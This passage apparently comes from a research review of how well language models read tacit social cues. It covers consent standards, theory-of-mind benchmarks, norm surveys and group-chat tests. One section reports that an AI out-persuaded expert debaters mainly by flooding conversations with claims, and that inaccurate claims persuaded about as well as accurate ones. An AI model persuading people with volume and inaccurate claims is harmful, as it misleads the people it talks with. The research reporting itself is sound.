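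It is also unclear how much the experts and the models disagreed. The review says in one place that the experts saw the difficult cases as potentially coercive or harmful, and in another that they recognised them as non-consensual. The first claim is much weaker, and someone could hold it while agreeing with the models that the encounter was probably consensual. Regret is an awkward test case for the same reason, since people sometimes regret things they freely chose.

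The characters are fictional and can't be asked what they wanted, so the experts' judgment is the only standard available. Other people don't always share it. *Study finds alcohol and relationship context skew perceptions of sexual consent* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that American college students' judgments also vary with alcohol, the type of relationship and the gender of the person judging. Vowels and Marcantonio compared the models only with specialists, so many ordinary readers may make the same mistakes as the models. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and drawing conclusions about their successors would require many more scenarios and a lay comparison group.

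### Which standard should a model learn?

The explicit standard describes most sexual encounters poorly. A model that treated it as a description would classify a large share of wanted sex as non-consensual, because the people involved communicated mainly without words. There is still good reason for a model that advises people to recommend the standard, because it can't observe the other person and its information usually comes from the one who hopes there was consent.

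The stakes also affect how much a hesitation should count. Suppose, for illustration, that going ahead against someone's wishes is 100 times as bad as stopping when they were willing. Then a person should stop whenever the chance that the partner is unwilling exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. If a pause raises that chance from 0.5% to 5%, the partner is still very likely willing, but the person should now stop. For the friend with the moving boxes, where the two mistakes are about equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the same pause would hardly matter. A model could judge the pause correctly in both cases and still give bad advice if it used the same threshold for both.

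One weakness of the explicit standard is that a model could also apply it to refusals. If only a clear no counted, the model would treat "maybe next time" as undecided and a reluctant "yeah" as consent. Clausen (2020), in *"Next Time" Means "No"*, argues that refusals should carry the same meaning in sexual situations as elsewhere, and proposes changing the definition of affirmative consent to reflect this. A model therefore needs descriptive knowledge of how people refuse to recognise a refusal in any form, and the explicit standard to decide what is enough for a yes. ChatGPT's advice in 2023 came close to this, since it called for verbal agreement before going ahead but treated hesitation alone as a reason to stop.

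Training text also contains older standards. In *The biased co-counsel*, researchers had ChatGPT-5 act as a defence lawyer in a sexual assault case under Greek law. Across 90 runs, the model frequently bypassed the current consent-based statutes. This may partly reflect the role, since a defence lawyer looks for whatever helps the client. Still, it suggests that a model can fall back on superseded rules even when the task specifies a legal system that has replaced them.

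Both standards fail in some cases. Clausen imagines four versions of an encounter between a man and a woman on a boat at sea. In two, the woman wants to have sex, and in the other two she goes along with it only because she is afraid of what he might do if she refused. Clausen stipulates that she appears equally enthusiastic every time, so no one could tell the versions apart even from a perfect recording of her words, pauses and glances. If he asked her directly, she might well say yes out of fear. The warning sign is that she has no way to leave, and a single written sentence can convey that.

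## Theory-of-mind benchmarks

The woman in Clausen's boat example shows no sign of fear, so an observer could infer it only from her situation. Psychologists have tested a simpler inference of this kind since the 1980s, using stories about people who don't know something that the reader knows. AI researchers borrowed the tests, and much of the argument over whether language models understand people is about the results.

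### What a false-belief test measures

In the classic version, Sally leaves a ball in a basket and goes away, and Ann moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know about the move. ToMi, a collection of computer-generated stories of this type, has items like this one, slightly shortened:

*Noah and Nathan enter the garden. The banana is in the basket. Nathan leaves. Noah moves the banana to the suitcase. Where will Nathan look for the banana?*

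The reader has to work out that Nathan was there when the banana was in the basket and missed the move, so he still believes it is in the basket and will act on that belief. A reader who only keeps track of the banana will say "suitcase". Children can usually work out this kind of false belief by the age of four or five.

Reading someone's discomfort is a different task from answering a question about the banana story, which gives every fact needed to work out the answer. Nothing in the moving-day example establishes what the friend feels, and the friend may be trying to hide any reluctance, whereas Nathan isn't hiding anything. A model could therefore track who saw what through a long story and still fail to notice that a guest is unhappy.

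### An early argument that text is the problem

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on ToMi and on SocialIQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. On SocialIQa, GPT-3 chose the correct answer from three options 55% of the time, more than 30 percentage points below people. On ToMi, it answered 60% of questions about characters' beliefs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, but 90 to 100% of factual questions about the same kind of story.

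Sap and colleagues suggested that the training text was partly to blame. Most of it was what they call static text, such as news articles, books and Wikipedia pages, which authors write for a general audience and which makes sense on its own. They described four limits of such text:

- Writers leave out what their readers already know, which is reporting bias again.
- Text contains the words someone chose, but not the ones they avoided, or why. If someone asks where Taylor lives and hears "Somewhere in the U.S.", they gather that the other person doesn't know or doesn't want to say, since a more specific answer would have been easy to give.
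- In conversation, listeners show immediately whether they have understood and how a remark affected them. Static text has no such feedback, so a model learns from clear and confusing passages alike.
- Most text follows one main character and describes that person's thoughts more fully than anyone else's.

Their results fit the last point best. GPT-3 was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate about the main character in a SocialIQa situation than about other people. In one item, Aubrey makes extra money by babysitting Tracey's kids for the summer. Asked what Tracey will want to do next, GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might want. This matters for tacit behaviour because the person who is bothered by something but doesn't say so is often not the main character in a written account.

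The rest of the argument was speculation, as Sap and colleagues acknowledged. They didn't test it by training models on different kinds of text. The argument also explains the SocialIQa result better than the ToMi one. Understanding a false-belief story depends on knowing who was in the room, which writers do mention, and GPT-3 seemed to go wrong by naming the last location mentioned. Still, Sap and colleagues made the testable prediction that simply making models bigger would probably not be the most effective way to give them social intelligence.

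### Adult-level scores on stories

Models soon did much better, and by 2024 researchers had reported that GPT-4 matched or beat people on several theory-of-mind tests, including tests of false belief. But one critic showed that small changes to the stories could lower a model's score. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, such criticisms led to a second generation of tests with more balanced questions that were guaranteed not to be in the training text.

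*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), by researchers at Google, Oxford and elsewhere, describes one of the harder tests. The researchers wrote seven new stories about matters such as infidelity, office rivalry and a death, and asked whether statements about the characters were true. The statements nest one mental state inside another. For example, "Ann thinks that Ben hopes that Cara believes him" contains three mental states, which makes it third-order, and the hardest statements contained six. More than 29,000 people in the UK each judged a single statement.

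People got 90.4% of these statements right and GPT-4 got 88.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. At the sixth order, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%. The researchers say GPT-4 exceeded adult performance there, but in their own analysis the difference wasn't statistically significant, and each order had only 14 different statements. At the fifth order, people were significantly better. The overall comparison probably favours people, because the human score is based on the majority's answer to each statement, and a majority can be right when many individuals are wrong.

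Google's PaLM scored 59.3%, while Flan-PaLM, which had the same pretraining and then further training, scored 84.3%. The further training may have taught Flan-PaLM something new about people, but it seems more likely that the ordinary text PaLM was trained on already contained most of what the test required. The result therefore weakens the claim that the text alone is to blame more than it weakens Sap and colleagues' proposals, since they had listed further training with human supervision as a possible remedy.

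These stories also put their social signals into words. If a character raises an eyebrow, the text describes it, so the reader knows it matters. The researchers caution that models with good scores may not do as well in dialogue.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2025, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken". The tests measure *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict or describe what someone else will do, think or feel, rather than *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that person. A model with only the literal kind might say that a friend seems reluctant to help with a move, but not suggest another day. Psychologists have had less reason to test the two abilities separately because people who have one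 usually have the other, but Riemer and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for language models.

They demonstrated this with 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. They measured how well a player adapts by its *regret*, which is the number of points it missed out on:

*regret = points from the best possible response − points earned*

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win scores 1 point, a draw 0, and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays Rock, playing Paper scores 1 point per round and playing at random averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. Riemer and colleagues also had each model predict its partner's moves, and calculated what the model's regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

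| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner's next move almost perfectly but played about as badly as if it had chosen at random. The model may have been following common written advice that was useless against this partner, since game theory textbooks recommend playing all three moves equally often so that no opponent can exploit the player. The newer Llama 3 70B did better, but its regret was still 0.24 per round when the researchers told it the partner's actual next move, three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the partner's habit from scratch.

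The DeepSeek model, trained to reason before answering, shows the opposite pattern, playing very well but predicting poorly. It was also much less consistent against partners that reacted to its moves. In Rock, Paper, Scissors its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the simple program, though it did better than the program in a coordination game. People also react to what others do. A friend who feels pushed into helping may say yes this time and then stop answering messages.

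More recent results are mixed. *EnactToM* (2026) has AI agents work on tasks in small groups, usually of three, and tests whether they know what the others believe. On the hard tasks, seven leading models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average, but no model completed the same task in all three attempts. In an average run, Gemini Pro answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly and completed 6.7% of the tasks. Part of this gap may have nothing to do with understanding others, because a single mistake in planning or communication can ruin a whole task.

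In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude spotted patterns in its opponents' behaviour and exploited them. On a scale where all-out nuclear war was 1,000, its forecasts missed the opponent's move by 85 points on average. GPT-5.2 missed by 97 and tended to underestimate aggression. But the opponents were other AI models, which may be easier for a model to predict than people are. The models also had to state a forecast every turn, which may have helped them act on their predictions.

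### Knowing what Mary doesn't know

Models can also fail to apply what they know when they are only reading. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had AI models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that passed strict checks by three people. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models must answer three questions: is Mary aware of the mould, will she pay or report it, and, once she has paid, was that reasonable? Because Mary can't see into the can, the correct answers are that she is unaware of the mould, she will pay, and paying was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

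| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15% is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o was repeatedly making the same mistake of judging people as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o had to predict what her neighbour would do. Reasoning step by step, it decided that the neighbour would keep away "upon knowing or suspecting that the toolbox contains a venomous snake". The neighbour has no way of knowing about the snake and would probably offer to help carry the toolbox.

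The near-perfect scores in the first column are weaker evidence of insight than they appear, because the person is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. A Llama model with one billion parameters scored 91.8% on this question, while a version three times its size scored 62.1%, so the smaller model's score seems to reflect a tendency to answer "no" more than insight. That explanation is less likely for the larger models, which have done well on other tests.

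When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person knew, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on what the person would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether the behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2% on the question about reasonableness. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. At least for Claude, most of the problem was a failure to use information it already had when it was needed. Similarly, the models in the taarof study applied what they had learned about Persian manners more readily in Persian.

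*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same gap between identifying what people know and predicting what they will do in three smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on what people knew but 28.9% on what they would do. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and a little extra training on related questions raised it to 69.7%. Worked examples improved behaviour prediction almost as much, but they lowered the model's score on judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

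The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Saxena and colleagues found a gap of at most 8.5 points on OpenToM, which has longer stories, and one model did better at the applied questions on a test about how mental states change over time. Scores on SimpleToM also depend on the set-up. Gu and colleagues had reported 54.6% for the same Llama model on whether behaviour was reasonable, about twice Saxena and colleagues' figure. GPT-5 is several releases behind the leading models of late 2026, so its scores don't show how well those models apply what they know.

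### Do better test scores help in conversation?

If story tests measured something useful in conversation, raising a model's scores on them should make it better to talk to. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took four methods that raise test scores and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Two methods change the prompt, for example by telling the model to take the other person's perspective, and two train the model further. The researchers compared the results on nine kinds of task, mostly in simulated conversations.

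None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement in tasks with a definite goal, such as maths, coding and editing documents. One of the trained Llama models scored 6.55 points lower in physics. In counselling and emotional support, the methods helped GPT-4o a little, with the best overall score on one set of conversations rising from 7.37 to 7.58. Training improved Llama's listening in the counselling conversations but lowered its ratings for ethical conduct.

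The researchers also asked 100 people to choose a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis, and talk it through over three rounds, ranking anonymous replies from different versions of a model. People showed no reliable preference between the versions. With GPT-4o, the unmodified model had an average rank of 2.53 out of four, and the best altered version had 2.43.

Users may not welcome a more attentive model. In one example, a user says "I took photos at an art gallery." The ordinary model offers to answer any questions, while the altered ones speculate about what the user might want to ask, which some people would appreciate and others would find presumptuous. The study is good evidence that these particular methods do little for users. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind in general, because the gains may have been too small to notice and it is unclear how much understanding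 people should help with physics.

### Short videos of social scenes

Story tests describe social signals in words, but in life an observer has to see them. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared people with more than 350 image, video and language models in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (2025). They cut hundreds of videos from an existing collection to three seconds each (Popular Science, *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues*). The clips showed people interacting, doing things side by side, or acting independently. Participants rated features of each scene from one to five (ScienceBlog, *AI Fails To Read Human Social Cues*), and the models had to predict those ratings. The questions included whether two people were communicating and whether the interaction was positive or negative (Marketplace,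 *AI can't read the room*, 2025).

People largely agreed with one another in their ratings of the clips, and no type of model matched them. The language models predicted these ratings better than the video models did, while the video models were better at predicting brain activity (Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions*). The language models' result doesn't necessarily favour text as a source of social understanding, because they never saw the clips. According to the conference abstract, the researchers collected captions written by people, who had already watched the scene and decided what was worth mentioning. If a caption says that two people are arguing, its writer has already interpreted the behaviour for the model.

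The result therefore fits the distinction between knowing about a signal and noticing it. Its main weakness is that the models tested were open source and didn't include all the latest ones even in early 2025, so it is poor evidence about what leading models can detect at the end of 2026.

### Out-persuading experts by text

In June 2026, researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI was better than expert humans at changing people's minds in typed conversations. One might not expect this if models were bad at reading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations, in which an AI or a human tried to persuade someone, usually about a UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose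 the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI shifted them by another 4.6. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Much of the advantage came from volume. The AI wrote almost 300 words per message with practically no delay, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and that number strongly predicted persuasiveness across the groups of humans and AIs. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion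 as accurate ones.

So the AI didn't need to be better than the experts at reading people to win. Reading people may not have helped the human persuaders much either. Those who said they relied mainly on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. A persuader who makes 37 claims can also hit on one that matters to the listener without first working out which one it will be.

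The result rules out some pessimistic views. An AI that constantly misjudged its partners would struggle to tie with coached debaters at their own pace. In the donation experiment, people also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers, though people who feel persuaded may rate everything about their partner more highly. The experiments can't show how well the AI would pick up on discomfort in someone's voice or face, because neither side could hear or see the other. That could have handicapped the human experts, who normally have those signals. Hackenburg and colleagues leave spoken and face-to-face persuasion to future research, but they cite recent studies of political messages that found video only slightly more persuasive than text.

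## Norm surveys: do models know what people approve and disapprove of?

Written text contains a great deal of information about what people in general approve of, though little about what one particular friend feels. As expected, models trained on text predict the results of norm surveys well. This is some of the strongest evidence against the idea that they have a distorted picture of social life.

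### Predicting the average American

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 555 scenarios, which pair each of 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a bus ride or a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). For each scenario, the researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating, then averaged its five estimates.

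The researchers scored GPT-4.5 by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the human averages, which was 0.68 points. They then scored each participant's ratings in the same way, and GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than all 555 participants. When they rounded its answers to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it still beat 553. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

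This ranking favours the models because they had to predict an average, while each person gave a personal rating. Suppose half of a group rates chewing gum in class at 3 and the other half at 9. The average is 6, so a model that answers 6 has no error, while everyone in the group is off by 3 points, including anyone who knows exactly how opinion is divided. A model could therefore rank above every participant without knowing anything they don't.

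Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is, not their own taste. This is plausible for belching in church but less so for doing a jigsaw puzzle in a bar. Asking people to predict the average rating as well would settle the question.

Even without the ranking, the results are evidence against the worry. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios, and GPT-5's for 91%. A model with a badly distorted view of what Americans approve of couldn't do that. But a model can match average ratings well and still be closer to some groups' norms than to others'. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of 11 models with those of 100 people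 and found that the models were closer to younger and higher-income groups.

### The errors models share

When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others usually erred in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. The scenarios below all come from GPT-4.5's ten largest errors, so the selection makes GPT-4.5 look worse than the others.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
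|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Run in one's own room | 5.15 | 8.03 | 7.14 | 7.85 | 6.22 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

Models may misjudge unremarkable conduct because people rarely write about it. People read from hymn books and prayer books in church every week, but a writer who mentions someone reading in church may well mean a novel. Similarly, teachers expect pupils to read in class, but a story is more likely to mention the pupil with a comic under the desk. Strimling and colleagues offer a related explanation for the church scenario: participants probably thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading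 as a solitary activity that could disrupt the service.

The conjecture fits the other errors less well. Waving to a friend in one's own room is very ordinary, yet only GPT-4.5 got it badly wrong, perhaps because the phrase is odd. People rarely write about running in their own rooms either, and all four models rated that as more acceptable than people did. Six of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors were too lenient. A lack of text might make a model's estimate unreliable, but it wouldn't always push the estimate towards disapproval. Asking separately about reading a hymn book and reading a novel in church would test the conjecture better.

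The mumbling error is the closest to tacit social behaviour, because lowering your voice in a cinema shows regard for others without putting it into words. Strimling and colleagues point out that "mumble" is usually a negative word, but that in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. All four models rated it as much ruder than people did. The models were too lenient about kissing, and the researchers suspect this is because films and novels show the romance more often than the annoyance of people sitting nearby.

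### The same norms in 90 societies

A model could do well on the American survey and still know little about how norms differ elsewhere. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used ratings from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers had four models predict the average rating of every scenario in every society.

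Within a society, the models were good at telling acceptable from unacceptable conduct. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with people's ratings. They were much worse at telling how societies differ in what they accept.

| Model | Size of differences between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation with which societies are stricter or more lenient | Average rating compared with people's | Respondents beaten, averaged over societies |
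|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.32 lower | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.64 lower | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.19 lower | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.44 lower | 58% |

All four models understated the measured differences between societies by more than half. Their answers also correlated only weakly with how strict each society was about a given scenario. Correcting for random noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised these correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

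The models beat nearly everyone in the United States, but the last column shows that GPT-5.4 beat fewer than half of the respondents in the average society, and only 2% in one society. The two studies used different scenarios and scales, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. All four models also rated conduct as less acceptable than people did on average, which worsens their results here.

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates of how societies differ correlated with the survey at an average of 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that people object to as vulgar. After finding this pattern in GPT-5, Eriksson and colleagues predicted that the other three models would show it too, and all three did.

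They suggest that people discuss cultural differences in vulgarity more openly in writing. A travel guide may warn tourists about kissing in public, but it is unlikely to mention how locals feel about someone reading a newspaper at the table. This is better evidence than the American errors that models know less about unremarkable conduct, but it is still indirect, because nobody counted how often the training text mentions each behaviour. The survey also covers only 15 behaviours.

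Prompts in local languages helped a little. Across 30 scenarios in 16 societies, they raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. They also increased the differences the models predicted between societies. Claude's rose from 41% to 82% of the size measured in the survey, but larger differences weren't necessarily more accurate. When the researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own language, the added differences matched the survey better in only two of the four models, and both gains were small compared with their margins of error.

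Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model recovered the difference between the two countries' answers, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Persian prompts had helped much more with taarof, perhaps because Persian text contains many of the phrases that taarof requires, whereas Arabic text isn't labelled by which Arab country's norms it reflects.

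When a user doesn't name a country, the models answer roughly as they would for the United States. Three models' answers were closest to their own answers for the United States, while Claude's were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. The models also had trouble with change over time. The researchers asked them for ratings from twenty years earlier as well, and compared the models' estimates of the change with the measured change. When the researchers left out listening to music on headphones, which has become far more acceptable, only Gemini's estimates were reliably related to the measured change.

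About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples weren't nationally representative. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the information or fail to use it, a question that also came up in the taarof study.

### What happens after someone breaks a norm

A model can correctly label an act as wrong and still fail to predict how people will respond to it. Their response depends on *metanorms*, the shared expectations about how people respond when someone breaks a norm, including when they let it pass. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on metanorms with NormReact, a set of 450 short descriptions of norm violations. In one, James wears underwear that belongs to his friend and his brother.

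The researchers asked 871 Americans how the violator and observers would feel, what the observers would do, and what the observers should do. The observers were close friends and family, coworkers and acquaintances, or strangers. The possible responses were doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the violator verbally or physically, telling an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating.

People expected close friends and family to do nothing in 22% of cases, coworkers and acquaintances in 38%, and strangers in 60%. Expected confrontation fell from 35% for close friends and family to 12.5% for coworkers and acquaintances and 8% for strangers. For example, a sister can tell James to give the underwear back, but a stranger who did so would also be breaking a norm.

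The six models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation and too little inaction. The smaller open-weight models made the largest error, over-predicting gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66%. The three commercial models and one open-weight model did shift towards "do nothing" for strangers. When asked what observers *should* do, the models switched from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

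People expected close friends and family to feel shame or guilt themselves in about 19% of cases, but the models predicted this in only 4 to 11%. Rai and colleagues point out that such feelings can lead someone to apologise on a relative's behalf or talk to them privately, instead of only condemning them.

### What the classification scores add

Rai and colleagues also reduced the eight responses to two, sanction or no sanction, and scored the models with a measure called F1. It combines *precision*, the share of predicted sanctions that people also expected, with *recall*, the share of expected sanctions that the model predicted:

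*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The models' average F1 was 0.48 for predicting what strangers would do. They scored higher for close ties and acquaintances, though the paper gives those scores as 0.8 and 0.7 in one passage and 0.69 and 0.56 in another. Rai and colleagues think the gap is probably because strangers mostly do nothing, which models struggle to predict.

Part of the drop comes from how F1 is calculated. A program that always predicted a sanction would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of cases in which people expect one. That share is at most 78% for close ties and 40% for strangers, so the program's F1 would be at most 0.88 and 0.57, respectively. Its score would fall with social distance even though its answers never changed. These figures are rough, since majority votes can differ from individual answers, but they suggest that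 the raw counts of gossip and confrontation are better evidence of harshness than the F1 scores.

Models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite errors. In predicting whether strangers would feel anger, contempt or disgust, Llama 4 Scout had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.69, so it caught nearly every reaction people expected but added many they didn't. Claude had a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.80, so it missed more than a quarter of the reactions people expected. A moderation system built on Llama might step in too often, while one built on Claude might overlook people who are upset.

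### Are people's expectations right?

NormReact compares models with people's expectations of one another, which can be wrong. Rai and colleagues suggest that their participants may already have overestimated punishment, in which case the models would be even further from real behaviour than the comparison shows.

Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, had 257 Dutch people report norm violations every day for two weeks. They gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. These high figures suggest that some of the gossip the models predicted may be realistic. But the participants decided what was worth reporting, and they were often the victims, who confront offenders far more than observers do. Confrontation was much rarer when one stranger had wronged another.

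Observation in public places supports people's expectation that most strangers won't confront someone who breaks a norm. In a field experiment described in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, about 15% of passengers directly reprimanded the person who had broken a norm, more than the 8% that NormReact's participants expected.

The passengers felt more negative about a large violation than a small one and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand, but they were no more likely to speak up. Molho and colleagues found that people confronted offenders slightly less often when they considered the act more wrong, and gossiped more. In NormReact, the models' predictions of a sanction rose more steeply with the observer's emotion than people's did, and several models predicted a sanction with near certainty at moderate emotion. The models seem to underestimate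 how often people are angry and keep it to themselves.

### Why models might expect too much punishment

Text that records conflict more often than tolerance could produce this error under the mention-rate formula. Rai and colleagues list excess moral outrage in the training text as one likely cause, but they didn't measure it.

The scenarios come from Reddit, where people tend to post about unusual or disputed conduct. This can't explain the gap by itself, because the human participants judged the same scenarios, but it might still matter if the models had been trained on similar threads. Strangers comment on these posts to pass judgment, and readers who don't much mind usually scroll past. A model that learned how strangers react from such threads would have almost no evidence about people who don't object. This is also a conjecture, but comparing Reddit scenarios with ones from people's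 diaries could test it.

Post-training is another possible cause. Rai and colleagues suggest that it may reward decisive answers, and that safety policies may push models towards open condemnation. The switch to confrontation in the "should" questions fits this explanation but doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. An assistant that gives advice might well recommend talking to the person directly, but advice columns do too. Rai and colleagues tested only post-trained models. Running the same questions on an open model before and after post-training would help to separate the two explanations.

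The models' answers also varied less than people's. A model that always gives the most likely response will overrepresent that response, even if its probabilities match the human frequencies. But doing nothing was the most common human response overall, so this effect alone should have produced too much inaction. It could produce too much gossip only if the model already assigned gossip the highest probability.

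Judging the acts more harshly than people do doesn't explain the results either, at least for the best models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the violations about as wrong as people did, and Claude rated them less wrong. All three still predicted too many sanctions, so their error is in predicting how people respond to violations.

### Recognising disapproval

Suppose a passenger is talking loudly on the phone on a bus. A model can correctly predict that other passengers will disapprove and still be wrong about what they will do, because that also depends on who feels entitled to object and what they might risk by objecting. Many will exchange a glance, sigh, or move to another seat. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), sanctions range from gossip and criticism to formal punishment, and convention determines which behaviours count as sanctions.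 A passenger who sighs may be reprimanding the caller or may just be tired.

NormReact's options don't include a glance, a sigh or a chilly silence. A participant who imagined passengers exchanging looks would probably have chosen "do nothing". The 60% figure for strangers may therefore include a good deal of tacit disapproval, and the survey can't show whether models would recognise it.

Conventions about disapproval also vary between countries. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* reports that in societies where people consider physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate, they consider gossip more appropriate. NormReact covers only the United States. The models' trouble with the 90 societies gives little reason to expect that they know these differences.

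*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests whether models notice disapproval directed at themselves. The researchers placed a model in a simulated group chat whose other members followed an unstated norm. In one kind of chat, students respond to bad exam results with dark jokes, so a sympathetic message is out of place. If the model broke the norm, the others showed disapproval in one of six ways, including a direct complaint, an eye-roll emoji, mocking imitation and ignoring the message. They then checked whether the model apologised, changed its tone or otherwise backed down within three turns.

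Claude Opus 4.7 did so after 84.3% of sanctions, Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%, and Mistral Medium 3.1, the weakest of the six models, after 57.6%. Across all models, the rate was 80.4% after a direct complaint but 61.4% after mockery, perhaps because the models sometimes took the mockery for friendly joking.

The best two models also learned from watching others, making fewer mistakes after their first one the more often they had seen the norm followed before it. The other four didn't. Some habits were hard to change in every model. The models complied 99.3% of the time when the group used first names, but only 64.3% when it used formal titles. They could see how everyone else was addressing each other, so a lack of information about the norm probably doesn't explain the difference.

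These results are weaker evidence about human groups than about simulated ones. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, played all the other members and judged the conversations. Jacniacki and Bilski didn't report how often models changed their tone when nobody had objected, so some of the apparent repairs may have been coincidence. The chats also had no timing, so a message left unanswered for two minutes would look the same as one left unanswered until the next day. In a real group chat, the shorter silence means little, but the longer one may be a sign of disapproval.

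## Speech-trained models: does adding recorded talk help?

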